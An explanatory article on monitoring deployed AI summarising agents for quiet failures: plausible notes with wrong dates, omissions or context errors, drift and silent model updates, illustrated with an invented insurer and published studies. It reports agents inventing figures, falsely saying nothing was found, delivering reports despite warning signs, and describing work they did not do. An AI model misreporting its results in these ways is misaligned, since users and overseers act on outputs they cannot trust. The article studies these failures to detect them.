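# Detecting quiet failure in deployed AI agents: monitoring for subtly wrong business summaries

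## What a quiet failure is

Companies use AI agents to summarise phone calls, case files and reports. These agents are programs that fetch records, pass them to a large language model (an AI system that reads and produces text) and deliver what the model writes. A quiet failure, which many authors call a "silent failure", occurs when an agent completes its task without raising an error but its output is wrong. The summary arrives on time, in good English and in the usual format, but contains, for example, a wrong date or verdict. In a crash, by contrast, the program stops or returns an error code, and an operator usually learns of it within minutes.

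Engineers catch crashes with generic monitoring, which tracks the same things for any business: uptime, latency (how long a reply takes), error codes, statistics on the inputs and general quality scores. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, notes that a machine-learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while their quality deteriorates. The US standards institute NIST lists "functionality monitoring" among six categories of monitoring for deployed AI, and defines it by the question "Does the system continue to work as intended?" For a summary, the answer depends on what the business intended, which an uptime chart doesn't show.

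### What a summarising agent does

In an invented example, an insurer's agent writes a short note on every claim. A policyholder calls to report a burst pipe. When the call ends, the phone system sends the agent a transcript. The agent then uses tools, which are functions that query a database or another company's service, to fetch the policy, the caller's earlier claims and the page of claims rules. It combines the transcript, the records, the rules and its standing instructions into one text. The model writes the note from that text, which is its only information about this claim. The agent passes the note to a claims handler, or straight to a payment system that reads a field such as "notified in time: yes".

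An error can enter at any of these steps without stopping the next one. Researchers have measured this most directly at the fetching step. When a program requests data over the web, the reply includes a status code, and 200 means success. A service may return 200 with an empty list because no record matched or because it could not interpret the query, and the agent cannot tell which. *SilentProbe* (Li and Guo, 2026) sent 219 deliberately altered requests to live commercial services from 27 vendors. The services returned an error in all 111 cases where they stated the input constraint in a form that software can check. They failed silently in 44 of the 61 cases where only the written documentation stated the constraint.

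The two researchers then gave twelve models ordinary tasks on these services. The models detected the silent failure in 12% of cases and repaired it in none. In 41% they wrongly told the user that there was nothing to find, and in 12% they invented a figure. These percentages show how models tend to respond to a silent failure, but not how often an insurer's database would produce one, because the researchers caused the faults on purpose and sent all the requests through one intermediary, Monid, with which both are affiliated. In the insurer's case, the agent searches for earlier claims with the policy number in the wrong format, gets no results, and writes "no earlier claims" in its note.

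A tool can also return wrong data that look right. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studies tool results that are well formed and carry the status 200 but contain a wrong number. In its experiments, agents tended to give a number even when warned that the result was suspect. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. A claims note with a compulsory yes-or-no field for timely notification does not allow that answer, so agents would probably fill it with guesses.

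Sometimes the data are sound and the agent computes the wrong thing from them. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a model that reports total revenue when the decision depends on revenue per customer, and a compliance report that counts all transactions when the regulator wanted only those in one jurisdiction. In a third example, the agent writes that it excluded trial accounts, but its query includes them. These are illustrations, without data on how often such errors occur, but the last one shows how an agent's account of its own work could be falsely reassuring.

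### The ancestor in cloud engineering

Operators of large data centres met a similar problem before language models were in wide use. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) drew on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and reported that most of them came from components that were still running but not working properly. Their simplest example is a server whose request-handling module hangs while another module keeps sending the heartbeat, a regular signal that the server is alive. The failure detector relies on heartbeats, so it reports the server as healthy even though the customer gets no reply.

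Huang and colleagues define gray failure in terms of an observer and one or more apps. The observer is the part of the system that gathers information on whether the system is failing. An app is a program, person or other system that relies on the service and separately assesses how well it works. A gray failure occurs when at least one app finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy. Huang and colleagues call this gap *differential observability*. Because the observer and an app can each find the system healthy or unhealthy, there are four possible cases.

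| | The app sees no problem | The app sees a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The observer reports health | No failure, or a latent one | Gray failure |
| The observer reports a fault | Early warning, or a false alarm | Crash or other open failure |

In one type of Azure incident, virtual machines (computers simulated in software, which customers rent) lost their network connection, for instance because of a driver bug. The failure-detection software still received their heartbeats, the regular signals that show a machine is running, because these traveled by a local route that did not use the external network. The software therefore detected no problem, and repairs began only after a user complained.

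Partial faults of this kind can do wide damage. Suppose a data centre has *n* core switches and each customer request fans out to *m* servers. The probability that a request crosses one particular switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*. With 10 switches and 50 servers, it is 99.5%. A single switch that drops packets at random can therefore delay nearly every request, and neighbouring switches do not route traffic around it because they still detect it as working. Adding spare switches makes this worse, since each one can develop the same fault. The problem persisted, and seven years later Li and Huang (2024) gave a talk under the same title to practitioners, again with case studies from Azure.

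Quiet failure in a summarising agent has the same structure as gray failure, with the agent's technical monitoring as the observer and the claims handler as the app. However, a program can detect that a reply hasn't arrived, while a handler who reads a false "notified in time" sees nothing to distinguish it from a correct note and has no reason to look further. On the strict definition, the failure starts in the top left cell of the table, where nobody sees a problem, although the insurer is already acting on false notes. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of incidents in one running agent system, calls such output "fail-plausible" and treats it as an escalation of gray failure.

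Huang and colleagues observed that gray failures tend to grow. A memory leak, for example, slows a server, then slows it badly, then crashes it, and only then does the observer register the failure. A wrong rule in a claims note may never crash anything, so it can persist until somebody checks a note against the rulebook or a dispute makes someone look at an old claim again.

The remedy they proposed applies better here. They argued for measuring several signs of health instead of a single heartbeat, and for measurements that approximate what the apps experience. They thought it impractical to reproduce every app's view, because a cloud provider has too many customers with different uses to track them all. An insurer with one claims department and one set of rules can more easily find out what its handlers rely on in a note and check for that, provided someone writes it down.

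### Which errors count, and where they come from

A *material error* is an error in a summary that could change what its reader decides or does. "Notified in time" on a late claim is material, because the handler may approve a claim that should have gone to review. A misspelt name for the plumber who stopped the leak is usually immaterial. The *material-error rate* is the share of summaries that contain at least one material error, so a summary with three counts once. No general quality score can separate material errors from immaterial ones. Naveed and colleagues divide a production system into layers, from data preparation to the business process that uses the output, and assign to the business layer the decision on whether a measurable change matters.

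*Faithfulness* is agreement between a summary and its source text. If the caller says the pipe burst in the kitchen and the note puts it in the bathroom, the note is unfaithful. A *context error* is a statement that matches the source text but is wrong under the business's current rules, definitions or records. For example, a note might describe a caller as "covered for water damage", as the caller said on the phone, when the policy lapsed last month. An *omission* is a fact in the source that the reader needs but the summary leaves out. If the caller mentions that the house had stood empty for ten weeks and the note leaves this out, the note has an omission even if every sentence in it is faithful.

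Some of these errors occur at a low, steady rate from the first day. Others arrive with *drift*, a change over time in the agent's inputs, in its behaviour or in the standard that its output must meet. The inputs drift when, after a storm, callers report three kinds of damage at once instead of one. Behaviour drifts when the model's supplier releases a new version and the notes become shorter and start to lose dates. The standard drifts when the insurer changes a rule, so that notes that would have been right last week are wrong today, although neither the calls nor the agent's writing has changed. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), a report on a webinar for software engineers, names drift as a source of significant errors in deployed agents. Drift matters here when it raises the material-error rate, but much drift is harmless. If more callers ring from mobile phones, for example, the input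 statistics may shift while the notes stay just as good.

### The insurer's rule change

The invented insurer's agent writes 1,000 notes a day, and 2% of them contain a material error. These 20 wrong notes are scattered across all types of claim and have no common cause. Water-damage claims account for 10% of the notes, or 100 a day, of which 2 are wrong. These claims form a *stratum*, a slice of the work that the insurer can monitor separately.

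Policyholders have had 60 days to report water damage. The insurer shortens the limit to 30 days and tells its staff, but nobody updates the rules the agent reads. Both limits give the same result for claims reported within 30 days or after more than 60, but the change makes the notes wrong for claims reported between day 31 and day 60. If a caller discovered the leak on 3 May and rang on 17 June, which is day 45, the agent writes "notified in time" although the claim is late. Suppose 20 of the 100 daily water-damage claims fall into this window, and none of them is among the 2 whose notes would have been wrong anyway.

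| Type of claim | Notes a day | Wrong before the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water damage | 100 | 2 (2%) | 22 (22%) |
| All other claims | 900 | 18 (2%) | 18 (2%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 40 (4%) |

The error rate in the stratum has risen elevenfold, while the overall rate has only doubled, from 2% to 4%. A manager who reads ten random notes the day after the change will probably find no errors. Yet the insurer now produces 20 extra wrong notes a day, or 600 in a 30-day month, all in the caller's favour. Both dates in the 17 June note match the transcript, but the note contains a context error because the standard changed.

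### Judges and how to measure them

Few companies will pay people to check 1,000 notes a day, so many use a *judge*, a language model that receives a summary and scores it or flags errors. A judge that reads the transcript alongside the note can flag the error that changed a kitchen to a bathroom. It has no basis for flagging the notification limit unless it also receives the current rule.

Two numbers describe how well a judge, or any other check, performs. *Sensitivity* is the share of wrong summaries that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of correct summaries that it passes. To measure them, the insurer needs a *reference set*, a collection of summaries that its own experts have labelled. Suppose the experts have found 100 notes to be wrong and another 100 to be correct. A judge that flags 80 of the wrong notes and passes 90 of the correct ones has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity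 of 90%. How far to trust a single flag also depends on how rare wrong notes are in the daily work. Since the model behind the judge can change, the insurer can keep a fixed part of the reference set as an *anchor set* and have the judge rescore it regularly, because a shift in the scores on unchanged notes means that the judge has changed.

Both numbers hold only for the kinds of error in the reference set and for the rules in force when the experts labelled it. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% on last year's notes may catch none of the 20 new errors a day, because last year's set contains no example of them. The labels also go out of date when the rules change. A note in the set that reads "notified in time" for a leak reported on day 45 is labelled "correct", and until an expert relabels it, the insurer will score any judge that applies the new limit as wrong on that note.

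## The kinds of error that a readable summary can hide

A reference set can only show how well a judge catches the errors in that set, so the insurer's experts need to know which kinds to look for. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY provide a list to start from in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026). They study hallucinations, which they define as claims in a summary that the source text contradicts or does not support. For their tests, a language model wrote fictional finance texts of about 500 words, most designed to provoke one type of error. For instance, a text designed to provoke a swapped entity names at least three similar banks or companies close together and interleaves their figures.

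Their list has ten types of error, which the following table illustrates with invented calls to the insurer.

| Error | What the caller says | What the note says |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped entity | "Marlow Builders drilled into the pipe, and Harlow Plumbing fixed it." | Harlow Plumbing drilled into the pipe. |
| Wrong number or date | "I found the leak on 3 May." | The caller found the leak on 13 May. |
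| Dropped negation | "The surveyor didn't find any earlier damage." | The surveyor found earlier damage. |
| Wrong order of events | "We left for Spain the day after the leak started." | The leak started the day after the family left for Spain. |
| Invented cause | "It froze on Sunday night. On Monday the kitchen was flooded." | Frost burst a pipe in the kitchen. |
| Unsupported inference | "This is my third claim in two years." | The caller does not maintain the property well. |
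| Invented detail | "A plumber came and fixed it." | A plumber replaced the valve the same day. |
| Merged claims | "The hall carpet is ruined. The sofa got wet, but it's dry now." | Water ruined the hall carpet and the sofa. |
| Lost qualifier | "The plumber thinks it may have been dripping for months." | The pipe had been dripping for months. |
| Overgeneralisation | "The pipes in the upstairs bathroom are lead." | The house has lead pipes. |

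A swapped entity, a wrong number or a dropped negation can be an error of a single word. If the caller who found the leak on 3 May rang on 9 June, she reported it on day 37, but the note has day 27, which is inside the new 30-day limit. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), reviewers found that a patient summary by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, gave a positive result for HINTS, an eye-movement test for patients with vertigo, when the result was negative.

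A summary can get the order of events wrong even when every event in it is real. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study run with the BBC, journalists rated AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared a man who had spent 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The journalist who rated the answer called it unfair to the police.

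A summary can also link true facts with an invented cause. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), a test on simulated primary-care records, an AI-written summary reported a decision to increase a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". According to the record, the decision was made because the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show how well the diabetes was controlled.

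Invented details often fill gaps. The emergency-department notes contained redactions, and GPT-4 filled these in 15 times, for example with "headache". It also made up outpatient follow-up 11 times. An unsupported inference is harder to dispute than an invented detail because it looks like a reasonable opinion. For example, three claims in two years could result from poor maintenance, old pipes or bad luck, and the caller didn't say which.

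Summarising easily produces merged claims, lost qualifiers and overgeneralisations, because shortening a text means dropping words. A summariser might shorten "the plumber thinks it may have been a slow leak" to "it was a slow leak" because the dropped words look like padding. If the insurer's policy excludes slow leaks, that change turns the plumber's guess into grounds for refusing the claim.

### What a comparison with the source misses

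The ten types include dropped qualifiers but not omissions of whole facts, such as the fact that a caller's house stood empty for ten weeks. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, point out that an omission leaves no words in the summary to inspect. A checker has to start from the source and decide what the summary should have included. It can do that if it has the transcript and has been told that empty houses matter to this insurer.

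A checker that receives only the transcript and the note cannot find a context error. The rule change made "notified in time" wrong for a leak reported on day 45, but the transcript and the note are identical under either rule. A method that compares only those two texts therefore has no basis for passing the note under the old rule and flagging it under the new one, even with a longer list of error types or a more capable judge.

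Such a checker can also flag a correct note. If the agent had the new rule and wrote "late, because the limit is 30 days", a checker comparing the note with the transcript would mark the limit as unsupported, since the caller never mentioned it. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) argue in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* that this effect has distorted published comparisons between people and models, because human writers more often add background knowledge on purpose and a source-only check counts it as hallucination. In their data, human summaries of scientific work fell below the models' average when the researchers checked claims against the source alone, and recovered when they checked them against outside knowledge.

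News assistants make context errors when they present an old article as current. When asked about bird flu in 2025, Copilot told a BBC reviewer that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and cited a BBC article from 2006. The EBU lists outdated information among the most common accuracy problems. Assistants named Francis as pope in three answers in May 2025, although he had died in April. One of those answers also included the date of his death.

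### Why the errors read well, and whom they harm

None of these errors makes a sentence awkward. Liu and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate summaries on a five-point scale, without telling them which ones people had written. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human summaries on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25 points, but all five models in the study scored 0.17 to 0.51 points below the human summaries on faithfulness and informativeness. The gaps are small, but someone who picks the summary that reads best would tend to pick the less accurate one. *For the record* (2026), a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that reviewers often prefer the AI's notes, which are well organised and thorough, but that some contain omissions or hallucinations serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

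A handler who suspects a mistake may not find it by asking the agent to write the summary again and comparing the two versions. Pawar and colleagues had models summarise each fictional finance text ten times, and in 99% of the cases with a hallucination, all ten versions had much the same meaning. Their measure groups summaries by overall similarity, so two that differ in a single figure can land in the same group. The finance texts were also designed to confuse. The result therefore shows that a model's versions rarely differ enough for a comparison of overall meaning to reveal the error, but not that the model repeats the same wrong figure every time.

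The tone of a summary also reveals little about its accuracy. The news assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, and the journalists complained that the assistants filled gaps in the evidence with confident explanations instead of saying that nobody knew.

The harm an error does depends on who reads the summary and on the circumstances of the claim. A claims handler can ignore the plumber's misspelt name, but it matters to a fraud investigator searching thousands of notes for a recurring plumber. A discovery date that is one day out is harmless on day 10 but can decide the claim on day 30. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) defines faithfulness separately for three audiences when evaluating clinical-trial summaries. Doctors need the dosing and the trial's patient selection criteria, patients need a fair account of risks and benefits, and payers need the main outcome and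 how the treatment compares with others. A summary that leaves out the dose could therefore mislead a doctor but still serve a payer well.

### Measured rates

Most measurements come from medicine and news, where professionals can check an output against a record or an article. Comparable figures for meeting notes, call notes and contracts are hard to find.

Williams had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 completed clinical trials for each of the three audiences, producing 1,800 summaries. Williams instructed the models to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data. One annotator scored 51 summaries against their trial records on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The summaries scored lowest on unsupported claims, with a mean of 1.55, compared with 2.29 for factual accuracy, 2.71 for selective reporting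 and 2.73 for the handling of statistics.

A mean score of 1.55 implies a minimum error rate. On a scale from 1 to 3, equal numbers of 1s and 3s would give a mean of 2, so a mean of 1.55 across 51 pairs requires 23 more 1s than 3s. At least 23 of the 51 summaries, or 45%, therefore got the lowest score for unsupported claims, despite the instruction to add nothing. Only one person scored the summaries, and a second annotator might have been more lenient about harmless background.

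Williams also ran an automatic tool over all 1,800 summaries to estimate whether each sentence followed from the trial record. The tool's scores had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims. When the models received related research abstracts along with the record, the tool's average score rose by a small but statistically significant 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives little reason to think that unsupported claims became rarer, because the tool does not track them.

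Researchers who count omissions usually find more of them than hallucinations. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected doctors' feedback on a tool that summarises real patients' charts. The doctors rated 75 of 208 summaries negatively and commented on 147. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that those comments flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations. Because these counts come from feedback rather than an audit of random summaries, the ratio may partly reflect what doctors notice. A doctor who knows the patient will notice a missing fact but may read past an invented one that sounds plausible. The gap was smaller in the evaluation of GPT-4's emergency-department summaries, where 47% of summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations.

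Lin and colleagues looked for omissions in summaries of 25 hospital stays written by a more recent model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their software picked out sentences from the patients' notes that looked important but had no counterpart in the summary, and two doctors independently reviewed the ten highest-ranked sentences for each stay. In 24 of the 25 summaries, both doctors confirmed at least one meaningful omission. The doctors did not read the full records for further gaps, so the summaries may have left out more. On the other hand, each sentence came with a language model's short explanation, which may have swayed the doctors, and the researchers included no unimportant sentences to test whether the doctors would reject them. The doctors also often disagreed about what mattered, as at least one of them counted 141 of the 250 sentences as meaningful omissions, but both counted only 71.

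AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the doctor's note, are the closest medical equivalent to an agent that summarises calls. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) compared six of them for primary care. All six left out words or content and some overgeneralised, but none got a name or a number wrong. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) reports that omissions are the most common error across studies of scribes. Numbers are not reliable in every system, though. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (2026), which used a small model, 15 surgeons made 150 comparisons and gave 35 low ratings for correctness, 26 of them in cases that at first looked like errors in counting the days since surgery.

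People make mistakes in summaries too. In the test on simulated primary-care records, clinicians found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in those written by other clinicians. An insurer that replaces handwritten notes with an agent's notes should therefore measure the error rate in both, or it may blame the agent for errors that were just as common before.

The largest count comes from an EBU study of AI answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025, and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most frequent problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). The EBU uses "context" to mean enough background for a non-expert to understand the answer, so a fault there is closer to an omission than to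 a context error. Gemini raised the overall sourcing figure, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers against 24% or less for the others. The insurer's agent does not have to search the web and cite what it finds, so much of the 45% would not apply to its notes.

These studies suggest that errors are anywhere from rare to nearly certain, and much of the variation comes from what each study counts. Williams cites work by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of medical summaries and found hallucinations in 1.47%. That is a share of sentences, while GPT-4's 42% is a share of summaries, so the two can't be compared directly. If hallucinations occur independently, a 20-sentence summary has a probability of 1 − 0.9853^20, or about 26%, of containing at least one. The clinicians classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, which lowers the probability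 of a major one to about 12%. Only the 12% resembles a material-error rate, and it still leaves out omissions.

Studies also define hallucination differently. *Beyond human ears* (2025), an article on the risks of AI scribes, notes that some researchers count only factual inaccuracies, while others include omissions and clinical inconsistencies. The texts used in a study also affect its error rate. Redacted notes can lead a model to fill in the blanks, and texts full of similar company names can lead it to swap them. An insurer can use the published studies to decide which errors to look for, but not to estimate its own error rate.

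### Stronger models and missing information

The BBC put questions to the same four assistants in December 2024 and again about six months later. Comparing the answers partly tests whether better models make these errors disappear, as developers often expect. The figures are shares of answers with a significant issue.

| Type of issue | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
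| Any | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Too little context | 22% | 13% |
| Confusion of opinion and fact | 12% | 3% |

The assistants improved on context and on separating opinion from fact by more than chance would readily explain. The fall in accuracy problems from 31% to 25% could be chance with samples of this size, and ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement in accuracy. It is also unclear how much stronger models contributed to these changes, because ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds and the BBC switched from paid to free versions of some assistants.

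Liu and colleagues tested more recent models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models) on five collections of texts, including very long documents and European legislation. In direct comparisons, the crowd workers ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. The researchers also split the summaries into single claims and checked them against outside sources. The models still made errors, especially in claims that required reasoning or combining several passages. Summarizing the insurer's notes requires this when the model counts the days between two dates or links a cause to an effect, but not when it copies a policy number. Williams found broadly similar error profiles in GPT-4o and the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, although 51 annotated pairs are too few to rule out a real difference.

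Models will probably continue to improve at avoiding errors that a careful reader of the transcript could avoid, such as swapped names, dropped negations and merged claims. A stronger model may also avoid some omissions, for example by inferring that ten weeks in an empty house matter to an insurer. But it cannot infer every fact that a particular company's handlers look for, and even the two doctors who reviewed the hospital summaries could not agree on which facts to look for.

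Other errors occur because the model never receives the information it needs. An AI scribe that works from audio alone cannot record the strength printed on a medicine box unless somebody reads it aloud. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) added video to recordings of simulated interviews about patients' medicines, which reduced omissions. With the video, the scribe got 98% of 2,160 data points right. Of its 46 errors, 36 were wrong entries, possibly including mix-ups between tablets of similar strength, and fixing the errors that remain would take a better model.

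The error after the insurer's rule change also comes from missing input. Even a model that copies dates and counts days correctly will keep writing "notified in time" on late claims until somebody updates the rules it is given.

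## How a working agent starts to write wrong summaries

The insurer's agent depends on many things that other people can change, including the notification limit. Callers, repair firms, database staff and the company that supplies the model all have their own reasons to change what they do, and few would think to warn the claims department. The table lists seven such changes, with invented examples.

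| What changes | Example at the insurer | Onset | Notes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases | A storm brings calls about roof, water and electrical damage at once | Sudden after a storm, gradual if the insurer's customers change | Notes on the new kind of call |
| Document template | A repair firm rearranges its report form | Sudden for each firm | Notes that draw on that firm's reports |
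| Retrieval index | The agent searches an old copy of the claims rules | Gradual, as more pages go out of date | Notes that depend on a changed page |
| Tool | The claims database starts to return only the ten newest records | Sudden | Notes on customers with more than ten records |
| Prompt | A manager adds a word limit to the instructions | Sudden | All notes, with most errors on long calls |
| Model version | The supplier replaces the model | Sudden, or gradual if the supplier moves its customers in stages | Possibly all notes |
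| Business rule | The time limit falls from 60 days to 30 | Sudden | Water-damage claims reported between day 31 and day 60 |

### Changes in what the agent receives

When the mix of cases changes, the material-error rate can rise even though the agent works exactly as before. Suppose that after the storm, 200 of the 1,000 daily calls each involve three kinds of damage, which the agent has rarely had to summarise, and 10% of the notes on these calls contain a material error. The other 800 notes still have an error rate of 2%. The insurer then gets 20 + 16 = 36 wrong notes a day instead of 20. The rate drops again once the storm claims decline, so someone who tests the agent two months later may find nothing wrong.

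A new document template causes errors when a program reads the document by position. The program might take the third line of every repair report as the date of discovery. If a firm inserts a line above it, the program reads whatever line is now third. The agent system that Wu studied had a similar fault in a program that read a model's output by counting lines. When the model left out a line, every later field shifted by one place, and users received messages with a row of separator characters as the title. That title looked odd enough to notice, but a repair date in place of a discovery date would not.

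An agent that has to find one page among thousands usually searches an index, a copy of the documents prepared for searching. If the job that refreshes the copy stops, the search still returns pages as quickly as before, but they are old versions. The resulting note is as wrong as if nobody had updated the rules, and the error is harder to explain because a manager who opens the rulebook finds the correct limit of 30 days. A refresh job can also fail to start. In Wu's system, a new daily job passed its tests and went into production but never ran, because its owner had to add it to the schedule by hand and didn't. There was no error message because a job that never runs writes no log.

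When a tool returns partial data, the agent may have no sign that anything is missing. If a customer has fourteen earlier claims and the database returns ten, the agent can write "no earlier water damage" because the two relevant claims are among the missing four. But agents often carry on even when there is a sign. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should. In 1,637 of its runs, the reason for holding back appeared only in a tool's result during the task: a tool failed, evidence conflicted, or a risk emerged. The agents held back in 62.6% of these runs. In 27.6%, they received the warning sign and went ahead anyway, which on an information task meant delivering the report with no hint of a problem. In most of the remaining runs, they never came across the sign. The split is approximate because a language model had to locate the sign in the log for two of the three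 types of warning.

### Changes to the prompt and the model

An agent's prompt, meaning its standing instructions, is easy to edit, but the effects of an edit are hard to foresee. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that Anthropic added to its programming agent, Claude Code, on 16 April 2026. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. After complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the instruction on 20 April. That evaluation concerned programming, but a word limit on claims notes could do more harm, because an agent that has to fit a forty-minute call into 80 words must leave facts out and may not know which ones the handler needs.

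Anthropic introduced the instruction on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, rates changing the model and prompt at the same time as the riskiest kind of update. It advises testing each change separately and then both together. In this case, the separate tests showed that the instruction also lowered the score of the older model, Opus 4.6.

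A company may not know that its model has changed. Programs often request a model by a general name, and the provider decides which version answers. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documentation of nine providers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two listed which version each general name stood for. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind that name several times. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users get without a matching public disclosure. The definition also covers changes to the safety filters, the system prompt and the routing of requests, so a company that requests a fixed version may still get different answers from one month to the next.

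Their study measures what providers disclose, not how often they change things. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tracked how often changes happen. Every hour, the researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints. An endpoint is an address where a provider offers a particular model. They recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely first pieces of text in its reply. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, but a lasting shift in their averages indicates that something has changed. In more than four months, they found 36 likely changes across six of the ten providers, or slightly more than one a year for each endpoint. The method detects new hardware as well as new models, and it doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse. It works only where the provider reveals the probabilities,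 as 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large gateway did.

Some changes make a large difference. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites an early case in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Others alter the content of answers and leave everything else the same, so that even a company that compares the old and new versions can miss them. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for such comparisons:

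*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* of the system produces for request *x*, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. *D* is the probability that this type differs between one version and the next, estimated on a fixed set of requests. If the new version writes "13 May" where the old one wrote "3 May", both have given an answer, so the change adds nothing to *D*. *RADE* acknowledges this and recommends also scoring whether the answers are correct.

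### When the provider's own tests miss the decline

In August 2025 the quality of Claude's answers fell for some customers, and Anthropic's evaluations did not detect it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the models. The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

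If the insurer had used Sonnet 4 directly from Anthropic, 8 of its 1,000 daily notes would have come from the wrong servers at the initial rate, and 160 at the peak rate, though not all of them would have contained an error. Through Amazon's cloud service, the share never rose above 0.18%, or about two notes a day. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, later requests in the same exchange tended to go to the same server. As a result, some users had repeated trouble while others had none, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

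The second bug, from 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, which a reader would notice at once. The third, more worrying for a summary, was a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip. It sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's choices. When a model copies a date from a transcript, the most likely word is usually the right one, so the substitute could easily be a plausible wrong date. The fault depended on conditions such as how many requests the chip was processing together, so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Anyone who reran a suspicious note might have got a correct one and stopped investigating.

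Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only late in the month. Willison's blog post *Anthropic status* (2025) quoted a company notice on 9 September that gave the dates of the Sonnet 4 bug, which had begun five weeks earlier. The company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on 12 September that Anthropic had found the causes, and the postmortem followed on 17 September.

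Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, made spot checks and tried the change on a small group first. Anthropic gives several reasons why these checks were not enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still complete a test task. An agent that writes a claims note in one pass has less chance to recover. The evaluations were also noisy. Even if every misrouted answer had been wrong, a fault in 0.8% of requests would have lowered a score by less than one percentage point. Privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change.

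Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous ones on the live systems. Seven months later, Claude Code's quality fell again, and neither the evaluations nor the staff's own use reproduced the problem at first. The word limit was one of three causes. Another was a bug, introduced on 26 March 2026, in a feature for clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour. The program should have cleared the reasoning once, but it did so at every later step, so the agent kept working while losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of test. According to InfoQ (2026), many of Anthropic's staff were using a different build of the program from the one customers used.

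One of those customers, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her own session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing straight away. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims. The problem affected the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not Anthropic's API, through which other programs call the model directly. An insurer using the same model could therefore have had the problem or not, depending on whether its developers built the agent with the SDK or called the API.

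### Twenty-two incidents in one running agent

Providers' postmortems cover only the provider's part of the pipeline. The most detailed record of what goes wrong in the rest is Wu's *When Errors Become Narratives* (June 2026). It studies a personal assistant that Wu, an independent researcher, built and runs on a single Mac. About 40 scheduled jobs collect material, pass it to language models from eight providers, and send digests and alerts to a messaging app. When the study ended, the system had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of single pieces of code) and 827 other checks.

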